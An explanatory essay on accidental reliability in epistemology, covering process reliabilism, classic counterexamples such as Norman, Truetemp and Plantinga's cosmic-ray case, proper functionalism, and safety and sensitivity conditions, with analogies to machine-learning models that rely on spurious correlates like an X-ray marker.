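# Accidental reliability: why frequent correct answers do not show that a system has captured the phenomenon

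## Success, reliability and the difference between a phenomenon and its correlate

A process is accidentally reliable when it gives a high proportion of correct answers because it happens to suit its circumstances. The process can be a person's way of forming beliefs, a measuring instrument, or a computer model that has learned from examples. In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, accidental reliability is a problem for a theory called process reliabilism. It also occurs in machine learning, where some models that did very well in testing turned out to rely on the wrong part of the image.

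The phenomenon is whatever a system is meant to detect or predict, such as a disease. A correlate is a feature that occurs with the phenomenon in some range of cases but is not part of it and has no stable causal tie to it. A system that responds only to the correlate is right whenever the two go together. If they go together in 95 of 100 cases, it scores 95%, the same as a system that responds to the disease itself and errs in 5 of 100. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives the example of a hospital whose model detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The model performs excellently in testing, partly because it responds to how much space the film shows above a patient's shoulders.

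### Reliability as a record and as a tendency

Reliability is the proportion of correct outputs that a process gives, or would give, over a stated range of cases. In the frequency sense, it depends only on actual outputs, so a blood test that gave 950 right answers in 1,000 was 95% reliable over those 1,000. In the propensity sense, it depends on how the process would perform, including in cases that never come up. A thermometer that is lost before anyone uses it has no record, but it may have been reliable in this sense.

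Process reliabilism, in the form most philosophers discuss, goes back to Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using phrases like "good grounds", which already presuppose justification. He observed that wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation often produce errors, whereas ordinary perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly produce truths. So he proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The proposal also fits the judgement that some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, and distant glimpses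 lead to more mistakes.

The simplest version of the theory is that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable belief-forming process produced it (Beddor 2026, *Reliabilism and its Rivals*). Goldman's own version has more parts. He treats a process as a general type of operation that turns inputs into outputs, because a single act of looking is either right or wrong and cannot be right 80% of the time. If the inputs include no beliefs, the process has to be reliable outright. If they do include beliefs, as in inference, the process need only be conditionally reliable, which means that enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are true, but the premises must themselves be justified. Goldman did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. He also did not specify how reliable a process must be, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist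 Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold at presumably quite a lot more than one half.

He also saw that "tendency" could mean either a long-run frequency or a propensity, and he deliberately left this open because people leave it open in ordinary thought. They assume that the success they have observed will roughly continue, and that it would also have held in realistic situations that never occurred. This assumption is usually harmless, but when success depends on a coincidence, the record may be excellent while the tendency is poor, or is good only as long as the coincidence lasts. Reliabilists also disagree about which situations should count. Among the options, Beddor mentions situations close to the believer's own and situations that are normal for the process.

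In his earlier theories of knowledge, Goldman examined the particular belief. In 1967 he asked whether the relevant fact had caused it, and in 1976 whether the same perception could have led to a false belief in some relevant alternative situation. In his 1979 theory he examined the general process instead, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes as a change from local to global reliabilism. Checking a process's overall record is a good way to detect guesswork, because guessers have poor records. It is much less obvious how this check could detect luck that has improved the record itself. Goldman's 1979 paper already discusses such a case, in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true.

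The idea had forerunners, and their differences matter more for accidental success than their agreement. In *Knowledge*, a short note of 1929, Ramsey held that a belief is knowledge if it is true, the believer is certain of it, and it came from a reliable process. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, finds more of the theory in a paper that Ramsey wrote in 1926. There Ramsey imagines a person who habitually concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. He says that the best degree of confidence in this conclusion is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. Under this standard, it does not matter whether the yellow has anything to do with the poison.

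In *An Analysis of Factual Knowledge*, Unger (1968) defined knowledge without reference to success rates. On his analysis, a man knows that something is so if and only if it is "not at all accidental" that he is right about it. Unger admitted that he had no theory of what makes something an accident, but he gave two examples. One man knows that a well-shuffled deck holds 99 white cards and one black card, concludes that the top card is white, and is right. Another works through a hundred additions on paper, checks each, and gets 99 of them right. Both methods succeed 99 times in 100, yet people say without hesitation that the second man knows the sums he got right, and they are torn about whether the first man knows the colour of his card. Unger could not explain this difference, but if it is real, the success rate cannot be its source.

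In 1973, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. In an example Beddor takes from the philosopher Richard Feldman, a perfectly reliable thermometer reads 98 when it is 98 degrees outside and would not read 98 if it were not. Armstrong's chapter *Non-Inferential Knowledge (2)* argues that knowledge not based on inference requires a law-like connection between the belief and the thing believed. Ramsey and Goldman thus considered how often a process succeeds, Unger whether its success is an accident, and Armstrong whether a law explains it. These criteria agree about good eyesight in daylight, but they may disagree about a process that is nearly always right although no law ties its output to the facts.

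### Lucky guesses, lucky circumstances and lucky records

Luck in how someone learns something doesn't always undermine what they know. In Unger's example, a man happens to overhear his employer planning to fire him, and so knows that he is going to lose his job. Yamada makes the same point in *Getting It Right By Accident*, arguing that a person can be lucky to know something without being right by luck. Similarly, if a chemist discovers a good test for lead by spilling something, the accident doesn't make the test any worse.

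A lucky guess differs from accidental reliability. Engel's *Epistemic Luck* describes a card player, Dylan, who is fond of the jack of hearts, comes to believe that it is on top of a freshly shuffled deck of 32 cards, and turns out to be right. Over many deals, this method would succeed about once in 32 times, so its record would readily show that it is unreliable.

A reliable process can also produce a true belief by luck when the circumstances are bad. In Bertrand Russell's 1948 example, quoted in OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a man looks at a stopped clock, thinks it is going, and happens to look at the moment when it is right. Reading clocks is a reliable way to tell the time. Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only what happens inside the believer as part of the process, so on this view the broken clock does not make the process unreliable, and the man's belief is justified. The belief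 is also true, but hardly anyone would say that he knows the time. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who showed in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

If the owner of the clock stopped at 8:14 looks at it only once a day, when the 8:14 train passes his window, he will be right every day for years. This is accidental reliability, because his whole record depends on a lucky match between the stopped hands and the railway timetable, whereas in the original story only a single answer was lucky. Vandenburgh draws a similar contrast between Russell's clock, where the luck is in the environment, and a model that relies on the wrong features, where the dependence on luck is built into the process.

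Reliability can be accidental, even though one expects accidents to be rare, because an outcome can be highly probable, given what someone did, and still be an accident. In Yamada's example, someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. This may be plain luck, even though a light going on will alert nearly any burglar.

The reliability of a process also depends on how broadly we describe it. Reading clocks is generally reliable, but reading this particular clock is very unreliable except at 8:14. Goldman recognised this problem and had no exact rule for choosing a description. The choice is a little easier for a trained model, because the model is a fixed rule once training ends, and we can assess that rule's record.

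### Two senses of capturing a phenomenon

A system can "capture" a phenomenon in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, its output depends on the phenomenon, or on a cause or effect whose tie to the phenomenon is stable, meaning that it holds throughout the range of cases in which people will use the system. A thermometer captures temperature in this sense, and a barometer captures approaching storms because it responds to falling air pressure, which helps cause them. Armstrong's law-like connection is a related but more demanding idea. The stopped clock does not capture the time even in the weaker sense, with or without the train, because its hands would stand at 8:14 whatever the hour.

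In the stronger sense, a system does all this and its internal parts and steps also correspond to those of the phenomenon. A computer simulation that calculates how pressure, temperature and wind in one region affect the next has such parts, at least roughly, whereas nothing inside a barometer corresponds to a weather front. The stronger kind of capture is often unnecessary, since sailors made good use of barometers long before anyone could simulate the weather. A system without even the weaker kind can stay right only while something else keeps its answers consistent with the facts.

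### Hospital A

An imaginary hospital, Hospital A, illustrates the difference. It has 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from patients with a certain lung disease and 500 from patients without it. Some X-rays show a lesion caused by the disease, and some have a marker printed in the corner. The marker comes from the machine in one X-ray room, where staff send most of the patients they already suspect of having the disease.

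The marker matches the patient's true condition in 95% of films. It appears on 475 films from ill patients and 25 from healthy ones. The lesion matches in 90%. It is visible on 450 films from ill patients, and 50 films from healthy patients show something that looks like it. The two features are independent given the patient's condition, so a film with a misleading marker is as likely as any other to be misleading about the lesion.

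One model answers "ill" whenever it finds the marker, and another whenever it finds the lesion. The 1,000 films then divide as follows.

| | Lesion model right | Lesion model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker model right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Marker model wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The marker model scores 95% and the lesion model 90%. On the 140 films where they disagree, the marker model is right 95 times and the lesion model 45 times. Anyone choosing by score would choose the marker model. Combining the two features would not help, because whichever way they conflict, the marker is more likely to be right. No yes-or-no rule that uses both therefore has an expected accuracy above 95%.

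But the lesion model is better grounded. It has captured the disease in the weaker sense, because a lesion is an effect of the disease wherever the patient is X-rayed. It has not captured the disease in the stronger sense, because a lesion detector need not contain anything that corresponds to how the illness develops. The marker also depends on the disease, but indirectly. Illness makes doctors suspicious, so they send the patient to a certain room, where the machine prints the marker. The marker is a correlate because this connection lasts only as long as the hospital's room plan, and another hospital may have a different plan.

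When a disease is rare, a rule can score even higher without using the film. Vandenburgh points out that if only 2% of patients have a disease, any model that rarely reports it will be right most of the time. A rule that always answers "healthy" would be correct for about 980 of 1,000 patients and miss all 20 who are ill. Its 98% is higher than either model's score at Hospital A, but only because the disease is rare. The rule does not use even a correlate of the disease, and on Hospital A's own films, half of them from ill patients, it would score 50%.

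Yamada's lottery player reasons similarly that, because only one of *n* tickets wins, this ticket will lose. With ten tickets the reasoning is right 90% of the time, and with a million it is right 99.9999% of the time. Still, people are reluctant to say that the player knows the ticket will lose, although they readily accept that memory gives knowledge and are well aware of how often it fails. Tang describes a similar weather forecaster, who knows that it rains on 70% of days in Bali and announces a 70% chance of rain every day, whatever the season. Over the long run the forecasts match the frequency of rain exactly, but they never distinguish wet days from dry ones.

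## Processes that are reliable by accident

A well-known objection to process reliabilism involves someone rather like the Bali forecaster. In *Warrant: The Current Debate*, Plantinga (1993) imagines that a burst of cosmic rays damages his brain. From then on, whenever he hears the word "prime", even in "prime ribs" or "prime rate", he comes to believe of some random number below 100,000 that it is not prime. Only 9,592 of these numbers are prime, so about 90% of these beliefs are true. If a friend mentions prime ribs and he comes to believe that 633 is not prime, he is right (it is 3 × 211), and the process has a good record, yet hardly anyone would say that he knows it. (Plantinga's own example of a true belief uses 631, which is actually prime.) Plantinga calls such a process "only accidentally reliable".

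### The other cases

Goldman raised the problem when he proposed his theory in 1979. If a benevolent demon made wishes come true, wishful thinking would be a reliable process. A man who believed that his lost ring would turn up, just because he wanted it to, would usually be right. Goldman expected most people to deny that such a belief is justified, though he admitted that intuitions about the case are not entirely clear. In the same paper, he described a person who, whenever he believes that something will be true of him a split second later, makes it true by believing it. These beliefs are never wrong, but Goldman saw no reason to call them justified, because a guarantee of truth can be "wholly fortuitous".

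Laurence BonJour published an example in 1980, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a man named Norman who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general or his own. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or feeling. BonJour also described a clairvoyant who has good reason to think that clairvoyance does not exist, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman's theory already had an answer to that case. The theory counts a belief as unjustified if the believer could have used another reliable process, such as weighing the scientific evidence, that would have led her to give the belief up. That answer does not cover Norman, because he has no such evidence to weigh.

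In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer (1990), a surgeon implants an accurate thermometer in Mr. Truetemp's head and connects it to his brain, where it produces true beliefs about the temperature around him. Mr. Truetemp does not know about the device and never wonders where these beliefs come from.

In an example from Plantinga, a brain lesion gives its victim many absurd beliefs, but it also makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. The process behind that belief occurs only in people with such a lesion, so it is never wrong. The victim has no symptoms he is aware of, and no doctor has told him about the lesion. In one version, three famous experts have just assured him that his brain is normal.

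In another of Plantinga's examples, a surgeon's mistake leaves a patient with a disorder that makes him believe, whenever his right shoulder hurts, that something is wrong with his left knee. He then develops a brain tumour that occasionally constricts a vein in his left knee and, at the same moment, causes a sharp pain in his right shoulder. The pain now indicates knee trouble, and the belief is right each time. This is the closest of these examples to the stopped clock and the 8:14 train, because the patient's success depends on a match between two unrelated misfortunes.

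### The argument they share

Put in terms of justification, the argument runs as follows.

1. If process reliabilism is true, then any belief that comes from a sufficiently reliable process is justified, unless the believer has evidence that should make him give it up.
2. In the case described, the belief comes from a sufficiently reliable process and the believer has no such evidence.
3. The belief is not justified.
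4. Therefore process reliabilism is false.

The argument about knowledge is the same, but with "knowledge" in place of "justified" and the added premise that the belief is true. The choice between the two versions matters because Goldman could say that Truetemp, like the man who looks at Russell's stopped clock, has a justified belief but does not know. BonJour's case and the demon are about justification, while Lehrer's is about knowledge. Plantinga's cases are about what he calls warrant, which is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. He thinks Goldman uses "justification" for nearly the same thing.

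Premise 3 rests on an intuition that has two possible explanations. One is that the subject has no idea why his beliefs are true. The other is that the process came about, or came to succeed, by accident. We can test these explanations by changing one part of a story and leaving the rest alone.

If Truetemp learned about the implant and spent a month comparing his beliefs with an ordinary thermometer, few people would deny that he was justified. Norman could check his clairvoyance in the same way. Similarly, Goldman says that people in the demon's world who noticed that wishes come true, and reasoned from this, would easily be justified, so he restricts his example to people who simply wish and believe. Ignorance therefore seems to matter a great deal in these cases, but it matters less in the cosmic-ray case. A victim who learned how rare primes are could reasonably be 90% confident that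 633 is not prime, but like Yamada's lottery player, he would have excellent odds and still not seem to know.

In 1993, Richard Feldman changed the cosmic-ray case to give the process a respectable origin while keeping the subject ignorant, according to *Another Counterexample to Plantinga's Proper Functionalism* (2010), a post by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger exapologist. Instead of cosmic rays, Feldman's version has an intelligent designer who deliberately made people who form these beliefs when they hear the word "prime". To Feldman and exapologist, the beliefs seem no better than those in the cosmic-ray case.

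| Case | Why the beliefs are mostly true | What the subject seems to lack | What the verdict mainly turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent demon | The demon fulfils wishes | Justification | The source of the success, and ignorance of it |
| Norman | His clairvoyance is perfectly reliable | Justification | Ignorance |
| Truetemp | The implant measures the temperature | Knowledge | Ignorance, and perhaps the implant's origin |
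| Brain lesion | The lesion causes the belief that it exists | Knowledge | Accidental origin |
| Cosmic rays | Few numbers are prime | Knowledge | Accidental origin, and the lack of any tie between belief and number |

The cases also differ in whether the belief depends on the fact it is about, a difference that philosophers discuss less often. If the room were warmer, Truetemp would believe that it was warmer, so he has captured the temperature in the weaker sense, just as a thermometer does. The lesion's victim likewise believes he has a lesion because he has one. But the cosmic-ray victim would believe "not prime" of 631, which is prime, as readily as of 633, which is not. He is therefore lucky each time he is right, while Truetemp is lucky to have his process, much as Unger's employee was lucky to overhear that he would lose his job.

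One response to the subjects' ignorance is to require that the believer have some reason to trust the process. Goldman considered and rejected several such requirements, partly because animals and young children have justified beliefs but no opinions about where their beliefs come from. Juan Comesaña's view, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires less. A belief must rest on some evidence, and the process of forming that belief on that evidence must be reliable. Norman has no evidence, so his belief fails. But Comesaña takes evidence to consist of mental states. If hearing the word "prime" counts as one, the cosmic-ray victim has evidence, and forming his kind of belief on it is about 90% reliable.

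### Approved lists

Goldman had several replies to the demon case. The first was to accept that wishful thinking is justified in the demon's world. The second was to judge a process only by its success in natural surroundings, where nobody arranges the facts to fit or frustrate people's beliefs. This rules out the demon case, but the other cases don't need a manipulator once the process is in place. Truetemp's thermometer works in an ordinary room, and primes are rare without anyone arranging it.

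Goldman's third reply was to judge a process by how reliable it is in our own world, whatever world the believer lives in. He then noticed that a demon who has been idle so far might soon start granting our wishes, which would make wishful thinking reliable here in the long run. So he suggested that we call beliefs justified when they come from processes that we *believe* to be reliable. In 1992 he developed this into what philosophers now call approved-list reliabilism. People first observe how well various processes work in the actual world and make mental lists of good and bad ones. When they later hear about a belief, they check the process that produced it against those lists.

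This explains the reaction to Norman quite well, because clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception and other powers that most people distrust. Wishful thinking is on the bad list, and the lesion and the cosmic rays produce something very like a hunch. Truetemp is harder to place. His beliefs feel like hunches, but they come from a thermometer, which most people trust. Whether the process resembles a hunch or a thermometer reading depends on how we describe it.

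However, explaining why people call a belief unjustified does not show that they are right. If people reject Norman's belief only because it reminds them of fortune-tellers, their reaction is weak evidence against a process that is stipulated never to be wrong. If the lists instead determined whether such judgments are true, "Norman is justified" would be true whenever his process was on the speaker's list, and people who trust astrology would speak truly when they called their astrologers justified. Goldman tried to accommodate both ideas in 1988 by distinguishing two kinds of justification, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A belief is strongly justified if its process is reliable, and weakly justified if the believer's community thinks the process is reliable. Norman and Truetemp then have strong but not weak justification, while an astrologer whose community trusts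 astrology has weak but not strong justification.

A further difficulty with accidental reliability is that people draw up their approved lists by looking at track records. The owner of the clock stopped at 8:14 would put it on his list because he has never seen it wrong. Someone who relies on approved lists will therefore reject unfamiliar processes, which are often not the ones that succeed by coincidence.

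### Primal systems and proper function

Other philosophers keep the requirement of actual reliability and add a condition about how the process came about. Jack Lyons has proposed that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from what he calls a primal system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the outputs of such a system do not result from reasoning that the person could observe by introspection, and the system developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Eyesight is the standard example. Lyons thinks that readers of BonJour's story distrust Norman's power because they assume he acquired it recently, perhaps from radioactive waste or a neurosurgical prank.

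Truetemp's implant, the lesion and the cosmic-ray damage all fail the second condition. The demon's world is harder for Lyons to handle. People do not reach wishful beliefs by steps they can introspect, and the tendency to form them may well be partly innate and partly learned, so Lyons would have to deny that it belongs to a cognitive system of the right kind. His account also implies that Norman would be justified if he had been born with clairvoyance and had learned to use it as infants learn to use their eyes. BonJour would presumably disagree, since this Norman still has no reason to trust his power. That objection counts against Lyons only if the original Norman was unjustified because he had no reason to trust his power, rather than because of how he acquired it.

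Plantinga's own theory, proper functionalism, also concerns origins. *Warrant and Proper Function* (Plantinga, 1993) argues that a belief has warrant only if it meets four conditions. First, the faculties that produced it must be working properly. Second, they must be in the kind of environment for which they were designed. On a planet where radiation from invisible elephants makes human visitors believe that a trumpet is sounding nearby, a visitor with healthy faculties who believes this does not know it, even if a trumpet happens to be sounding in a soundproof booth. Third, the relevant part of the design must aim at true belief, because some faculties have other purposes. A patient's hopefulness, for instance, may help him survive a disease precisely because it goes beyond the evidence. Fourth, the design must be a good one, meaning that beliefs formed according to it in the right environment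 have a high objective probability of being true. An incompetent deity might aim at truth and still produce creatures who are nearly always wrong.

The fourth condition keeps what Plantinga thinks is right about reliabilism, and the first is meant to exclude accidents. He uses "design" to mean the way a thing is supposed to work, as when a doctor says that a heart is beating too fast, and he does not assume at the outset that anyone planned it. He compares the lesion victim's belief to the noise a refrigerator makes when a screwdriver touches a certain wire. The noise results from the refrigerator's construction but is not part of its purpose. Similarly, a brain may respond to a lesion by producing a true belief about it, though this is not part of how the brain is supposed to work. The cosmic-ray victim also fails the first condition, and ordinary wishful thinking fails the condition about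 aiming at truth, with or without a demon.

Truetemp and Norman are harder cases. Plantinga allows that a thing can acquire a new design plan, as a refrigerator does when its owner rebuilds it as a food warmer. If aliens redesigned our minds for aesthetic purposes, Plantinga argues, our beliefs would lack warrant because the new plan would not aim at truth. But Truetemp's surgeon did aim at truth, and his device is a good one, so it is hard to see which condition Truetemp fails. The same problem arises in exapologist's example of a device that gives someone a true belief about the position of one of Jupiter's moons whenever he hears the word "Jupiter" or even "Elvis Presley". By exapologist's account, Plantinga answered a similar case of Lehrer's by arguing that such a belief loses its warrant once the believer realises that he is like other people and that most of them lack this power. That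 may well be right, but it relies on what the believer knows about himself rather than on how his faculties came about.

Feldman's designed version of the cosmic-ray case is harder still for Plantinga, because it appears to meet all four conditions. In the comments on exapologist's post, the philosopher Mike Almeida accepts the consequence. He argues that if God had made people this way, it would be no coincidence that their beliefs were true, and the beliefs would have warrant. He compares them to people who believe "that's a live tree" whenever they see a tree, alive or dead, and who are usually right because most trees are alive. The comparison is a good one, but it seems to support the opposite conclusion, because people who cannot tell a dead tree from a live one do not seem to know that the tree in front of them is alive, whoever made them. Designing a process deliberately does not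 make its answers depend on the facts.

Michael Bergmann has adapted the theory to justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, he holds that a belief is justified if it meets Plantinga's conditions other than the one about the environment, and if the believer does not take it to be defeated (undermined by something else he has learned). Bergmann leaves out the environment because of another imaginary population, exactly like us except that a malicious demon feeds them false experiences. Most people think that these victims are justified even though they are nearly always wrong. Bergmann can agree, because their faculties would succeed in the environment they were designed for. By the same reasoning, a benevolent demon who made wishful beliefs come true would not make them justified. Bergmann would also have to call Norman justified if clairvoyance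 were part of Norman's design, aimed at truth and was good at finding it, since Norman does not think that anything undermines his belief.

### Swampman

If warrant depends on a faculty's history, a creature without a history should have no warranted beliefs. Ernest Sosa raised this objection in 1993, using a story by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing beside it. By chance, the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into an exact duplicate of him. This Swampman walks away, sees the road and believes there is a road ahead. Sosa thought such a creature could have warranted beliefs soon after its creation, if not at once. But nobody designed Swampman and it did not evolve, so it appears to have no design plan. Lyons faces the same objection, since Swampman's eyesight did not develop through learning or any other process.

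The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several answers to the Swampman story. Plantinga and Peter Graham doubt that the story is possible, and they suggest that if it is, Swampman might acquire proper functions in some other way. Bergmann argues that we credit Swampman with good beliefs only because they seem to fit his experiences, and that they seem to fit only because we already think of him as functioning properly. Kenneth Boyce and Andrew Moon trace the intuition about Swampman to the general principle that if one creature's belief is warranted, so is the same belief formed in the same way by another creature in a similar environment. They argue that this principle has counterexamples.

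Boyce and Plantinga offer a fourth answer. They suggest that Swampman's beliefs are reliable merely by accident, so that his position is like a Gettier case and his beliefs lack warrant. This fits the view in *Proper Functionalism* (Boyce and Plantinga 2012) that every analysis of warrant will fail unless it gives proper function a central place. But their suggestion fails to distinguish two kinds of accident. Although Swampman came to have eyes by accident, it is no accident that they show him the road, because light from the road reaches them and they respond to it exactly as Davidson's did. Like the chemist's test for lead, his eyes seem no worse for their accidental origin. If so, a design history is not necessary for knowledge, and Feldman's case suggests that it is not sufficient either.

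Plantinga has conceded that his original four conditions are not sufficient, though for a different reason. In his example, he tells someone that he owns a Chevrolet van. He does not know that the university has just had his van towed away and destroyed, or that he has just won another Chevrolet van in a contest. His faculties are working properly on the planet they were designed for, but he is right by luck. He now adds that the immediate surroundings must also be favourable, and he has revised his account of what makes them favourable more than once.

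### Abilities that belong to the agent

John Greco's proposal depends less on the distant past. In *Agent Reliabilism* (1999) he objected that simple reliabilism allows knowledge to come from "strange and fleeting" processes, and he argued that it must come from the stable and reliable dispositions that make up a person's cognitive character. The person must be reliable, not just some process inside him. A quirk caused by a burst of cosmic rays or a sudden lesion is not part of his character in this sense. Swampman, however, could qualify as soon as his dispositions were stable, because it does not matter how he acquired them.

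But a strange process can also be stable. Plantinga notes that the lesion in his example might develop before birth and give its victim the same disposition for life. Truetemp's implant might work for forty years. If Greco required only stability, both men would have knowledge. In later work he therefore put more weight on integration, the requirement that a disposition cooperate with the rest of the person's cognitive system. A man with an integrated sense of temperature would doubt it when he had a fever, notice if it registered a frozen pond as warm, and use it when he chose a coat. Lehrer's Truetemp apparently does none of this. After some years he might, and by then many people would be inclined to say that he knows the temperature. It is hard to tell how much of that change is due to integration itself, because after years of checking his hunches against things like frozen ponds, he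 would also have plenty of evidence that they are accurate.

Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed, reliably enough, when one tries. A belief is apt if it is correct *because* the believer exercised a competence, and in Sosa's 2007 account, to know something is to believe it aptly. This answers the cosmic-ray case better than any of the replies so far. The victim is right about 633 because most numbers are not prime, not because of any ability of his. The same seems true of the version with a designer. In the benevolent demon's world, beliefs come true because of what the demon does, so they are not apt either, although someone might object that the demon acts only because of the wish.

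Truetemp is again the difficult case, since his beliefs are correct because the implant works. To deny that he knows, Sosa would have to say that the implant's success is not Truetemp's own. Yet nobody credits the surgeon for what people see through artificial lenses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general worry about such theories. If a competence is just a general tendency to be right about some subject, it cannot explain why one particular belief is good, since a person who is usually careless may form this belief very carefully. If a competence is instead a tendency to be right when using a certain process, the theory is hardly different from process reliabilism. Sosa's examples of competences include good eyesight and colour vision, which were also standard examples of reliable processes. His view may still differ in requiring that a belief be correct because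 of a competence, but he then has to explain what this takes beyond the belief being held because of one.

### Accepting that the beliefs are justified

A reliabilist can also reject premise 3 and say that Norman's belief is justified, or even that he knows where the President is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the claim about knowledge is easier to accept, because the word "justified" suggests that a person can offer something in defence of his belief. Reliabilists can compare Norman to the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones but cannot say how. Many people think that the chicken-sexer knows which chicks are male. If they are right, a person can know something without being able to explain his method. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a working chicken-sexer would normally have heard that his answers are good, and Norman has not.

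BonJour's case depends heavily on the claim that Norman is irresponsible to believe something for which he has no reason. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that BonJour's arguments rely on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. For instance, responsibility may be the wrong thing to ask about when a belief simply occurs to someone, as most perceptual beliefs do. On the same side, Almeida imagines that you learn after your death that God had given you a special ability to locate Jupiter, which you never noticed. Almeida thinks you would not reply that your beliefs had lacked warrant all along. Still, you might reply that your beliefs had been true but that you had not been entitled to be so sure of them.

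The verdict is fairly easy to accept in the cases of Norman and Truetemp, since both men respond to the facts their beliefs are about. It is much harder to accept in the cosmic-ray case. Goldman's theory allows some error, and a 90% success rate is better than many people achieve when they try to recognise a face at a distance. A reliabilist who goes by success rates alone therefore seems to have no principled way to accept Truetemp's belief and reject the belief about 633. He could raise the threshold, but a critic could then choose a property rarer than being prime. Fewer than 1 in 300 of the numbers below 100,000 are perfect squares, so a victim who believed of random numbers in that range that they were not perfect squares would be right more than 99% of the time.

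The remaining replies all require something besides a truth ratio, but they differ in what. Suppose two people each give the temperature correctly 99 times in 100 without looking at a thermometer. Plantinga, Bergmann and Lyons would ask how each person acquired the knack, and might credit one but not the other even if their brains now worked the same way. Greco and Sosa would ask whether the knack is the person's own ability, and Greco would also ask whether it works together with everything else the person can do. Someone using Goldman's approved lists would compare the knack with methods that people already trust, and the answer could be different in fifty years. None of these inquiries directly settles whether either person would have given a different figure if the day had been colder.

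## Whether the answer could easily have been wrong

In 1981 Robert Nozick built this kind of question into his definition of knowledge. A working thermometer would have given a different reading if the day had been colder, and on Nozick's view a person who knows something would likewise not have believed it if it had been false. Accounts like his explain accidental success by what would have happened if things had been different. On these accounts, the origin of the process does not matter, and its success rate matters only indirectly.

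### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers state these conditions in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A world is close to ours if little would have to change to bring it about.

A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not hold it if it were false, meaning that they do not hold it in the closest worlds where it is false. Nozick also required that the person would hold the belief if it were true. Yamada takes this second requirement to cover a range of close worlds, because every true belief would meet it if only the actual world counted.

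A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in close possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended versions of this condition. Engel's *Epistemic Luck* distinguishes strong safety, which requires truth in all of these worlds, from weak safety, which requires it in the overwhelming majority.

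To test for sensitivity, we consider the nearest world where the belief is false, however far away that is, whereas to test for safety, we look for errors only in nearby worlds. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, shows the difference with an example that goes back to Sosa. Ernie drops a bag into the rubbish chute of his high-rise building and believes, a few minutes later, that it is in the basement. He seems to know this. But if the bag had stuck on the third floor, he would still have believed it was in the basement, so his belief is not sensitive. It is safe as long as the chute is in good order, because a lot would have to change for the bag to get stuck. If the chute had a snag that could easily have caught the bag, the belief would be unsafe, but then we would no longer want to say that Ernie knows.

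Sensitivity has another awkward consequence, which Yamada illustrates with a cow lying in a field. A realistic decoy duck is hidden behind the cow. A passer-by sees the cow and believes there is a cow. This belief is sensitive, because without the cow she would have seen the decoy and believed there was a duck. She then infers that there is an animal in the field. That belief is not sensitive, because without the cow the decoy would still have led her to believe it, wrongly. If knowledge required sensitivity, she would know that there was a cow but not that there was an animal.

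The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups both conditions with theories on which knowledge requires some form of reliability, but neither condition is a success rate. Suppose Lottie's lottery ticket has lost, and she believes this only because the odds were so long. Pritchard points out that she could learn the result from a newspaper, even though a misprint is more likely than a win in a big lottery. Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-risk virtue epistemology*, explains that a very improbable event could still easily have happened. Lottie would have won if a few coloured balls had fallen differently, whereas a great deal would have to change for North Korea to win the football World Cup.

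This helps with the cosmic-ray victim and his beliefs about primes. A rarer property would raise his success rate, but one of the exceptions could still easily have come to mind. One complication is that his belief that 633 is not prime could not have been false, since 633 is not prime in any possible world. Pritchard responds with the example of a man whose broken calculator produces random answers and happens to show 156 for 12 × 13. The man's belief that 12 × 13 is 156 could not have been false, but he could easily have formed a false belief about the product in the same way. Pritchard therefore counts all the beliefs that someone might easily have formed on the same basis.

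That repair may not be enough. Schwarz's blog post *Epistemic Luck* objects that if a fact holds in all close worlds, any belief in it counts as safe, even though someone can be right about it by luck. Engel's article gives an example from Avram Hiller and Ram Neta. Smith has good but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Smith knows nothing about Brown, who has no musical talent and will not win a Grammy in any close world. Smith's belief is therefore safe, but Smith is right by luck.

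### Fake barns and blue buses

In an example that Goldman published in 1976, Henry drives through an area full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. His eyes are working well, and the barn itself causes his belief, yet many philosophers deny that he knows. Sensitivity and safety both support them, because he would have believed the same thing if he had been looking at a façade, and he could easily have been looking at one. Vandenburgh suggests that generative AI could produce real cases of this kind. If enough of the photographs on a social network are fake, someone who sees a genuine one cannot know that it is genuine without further evidence.

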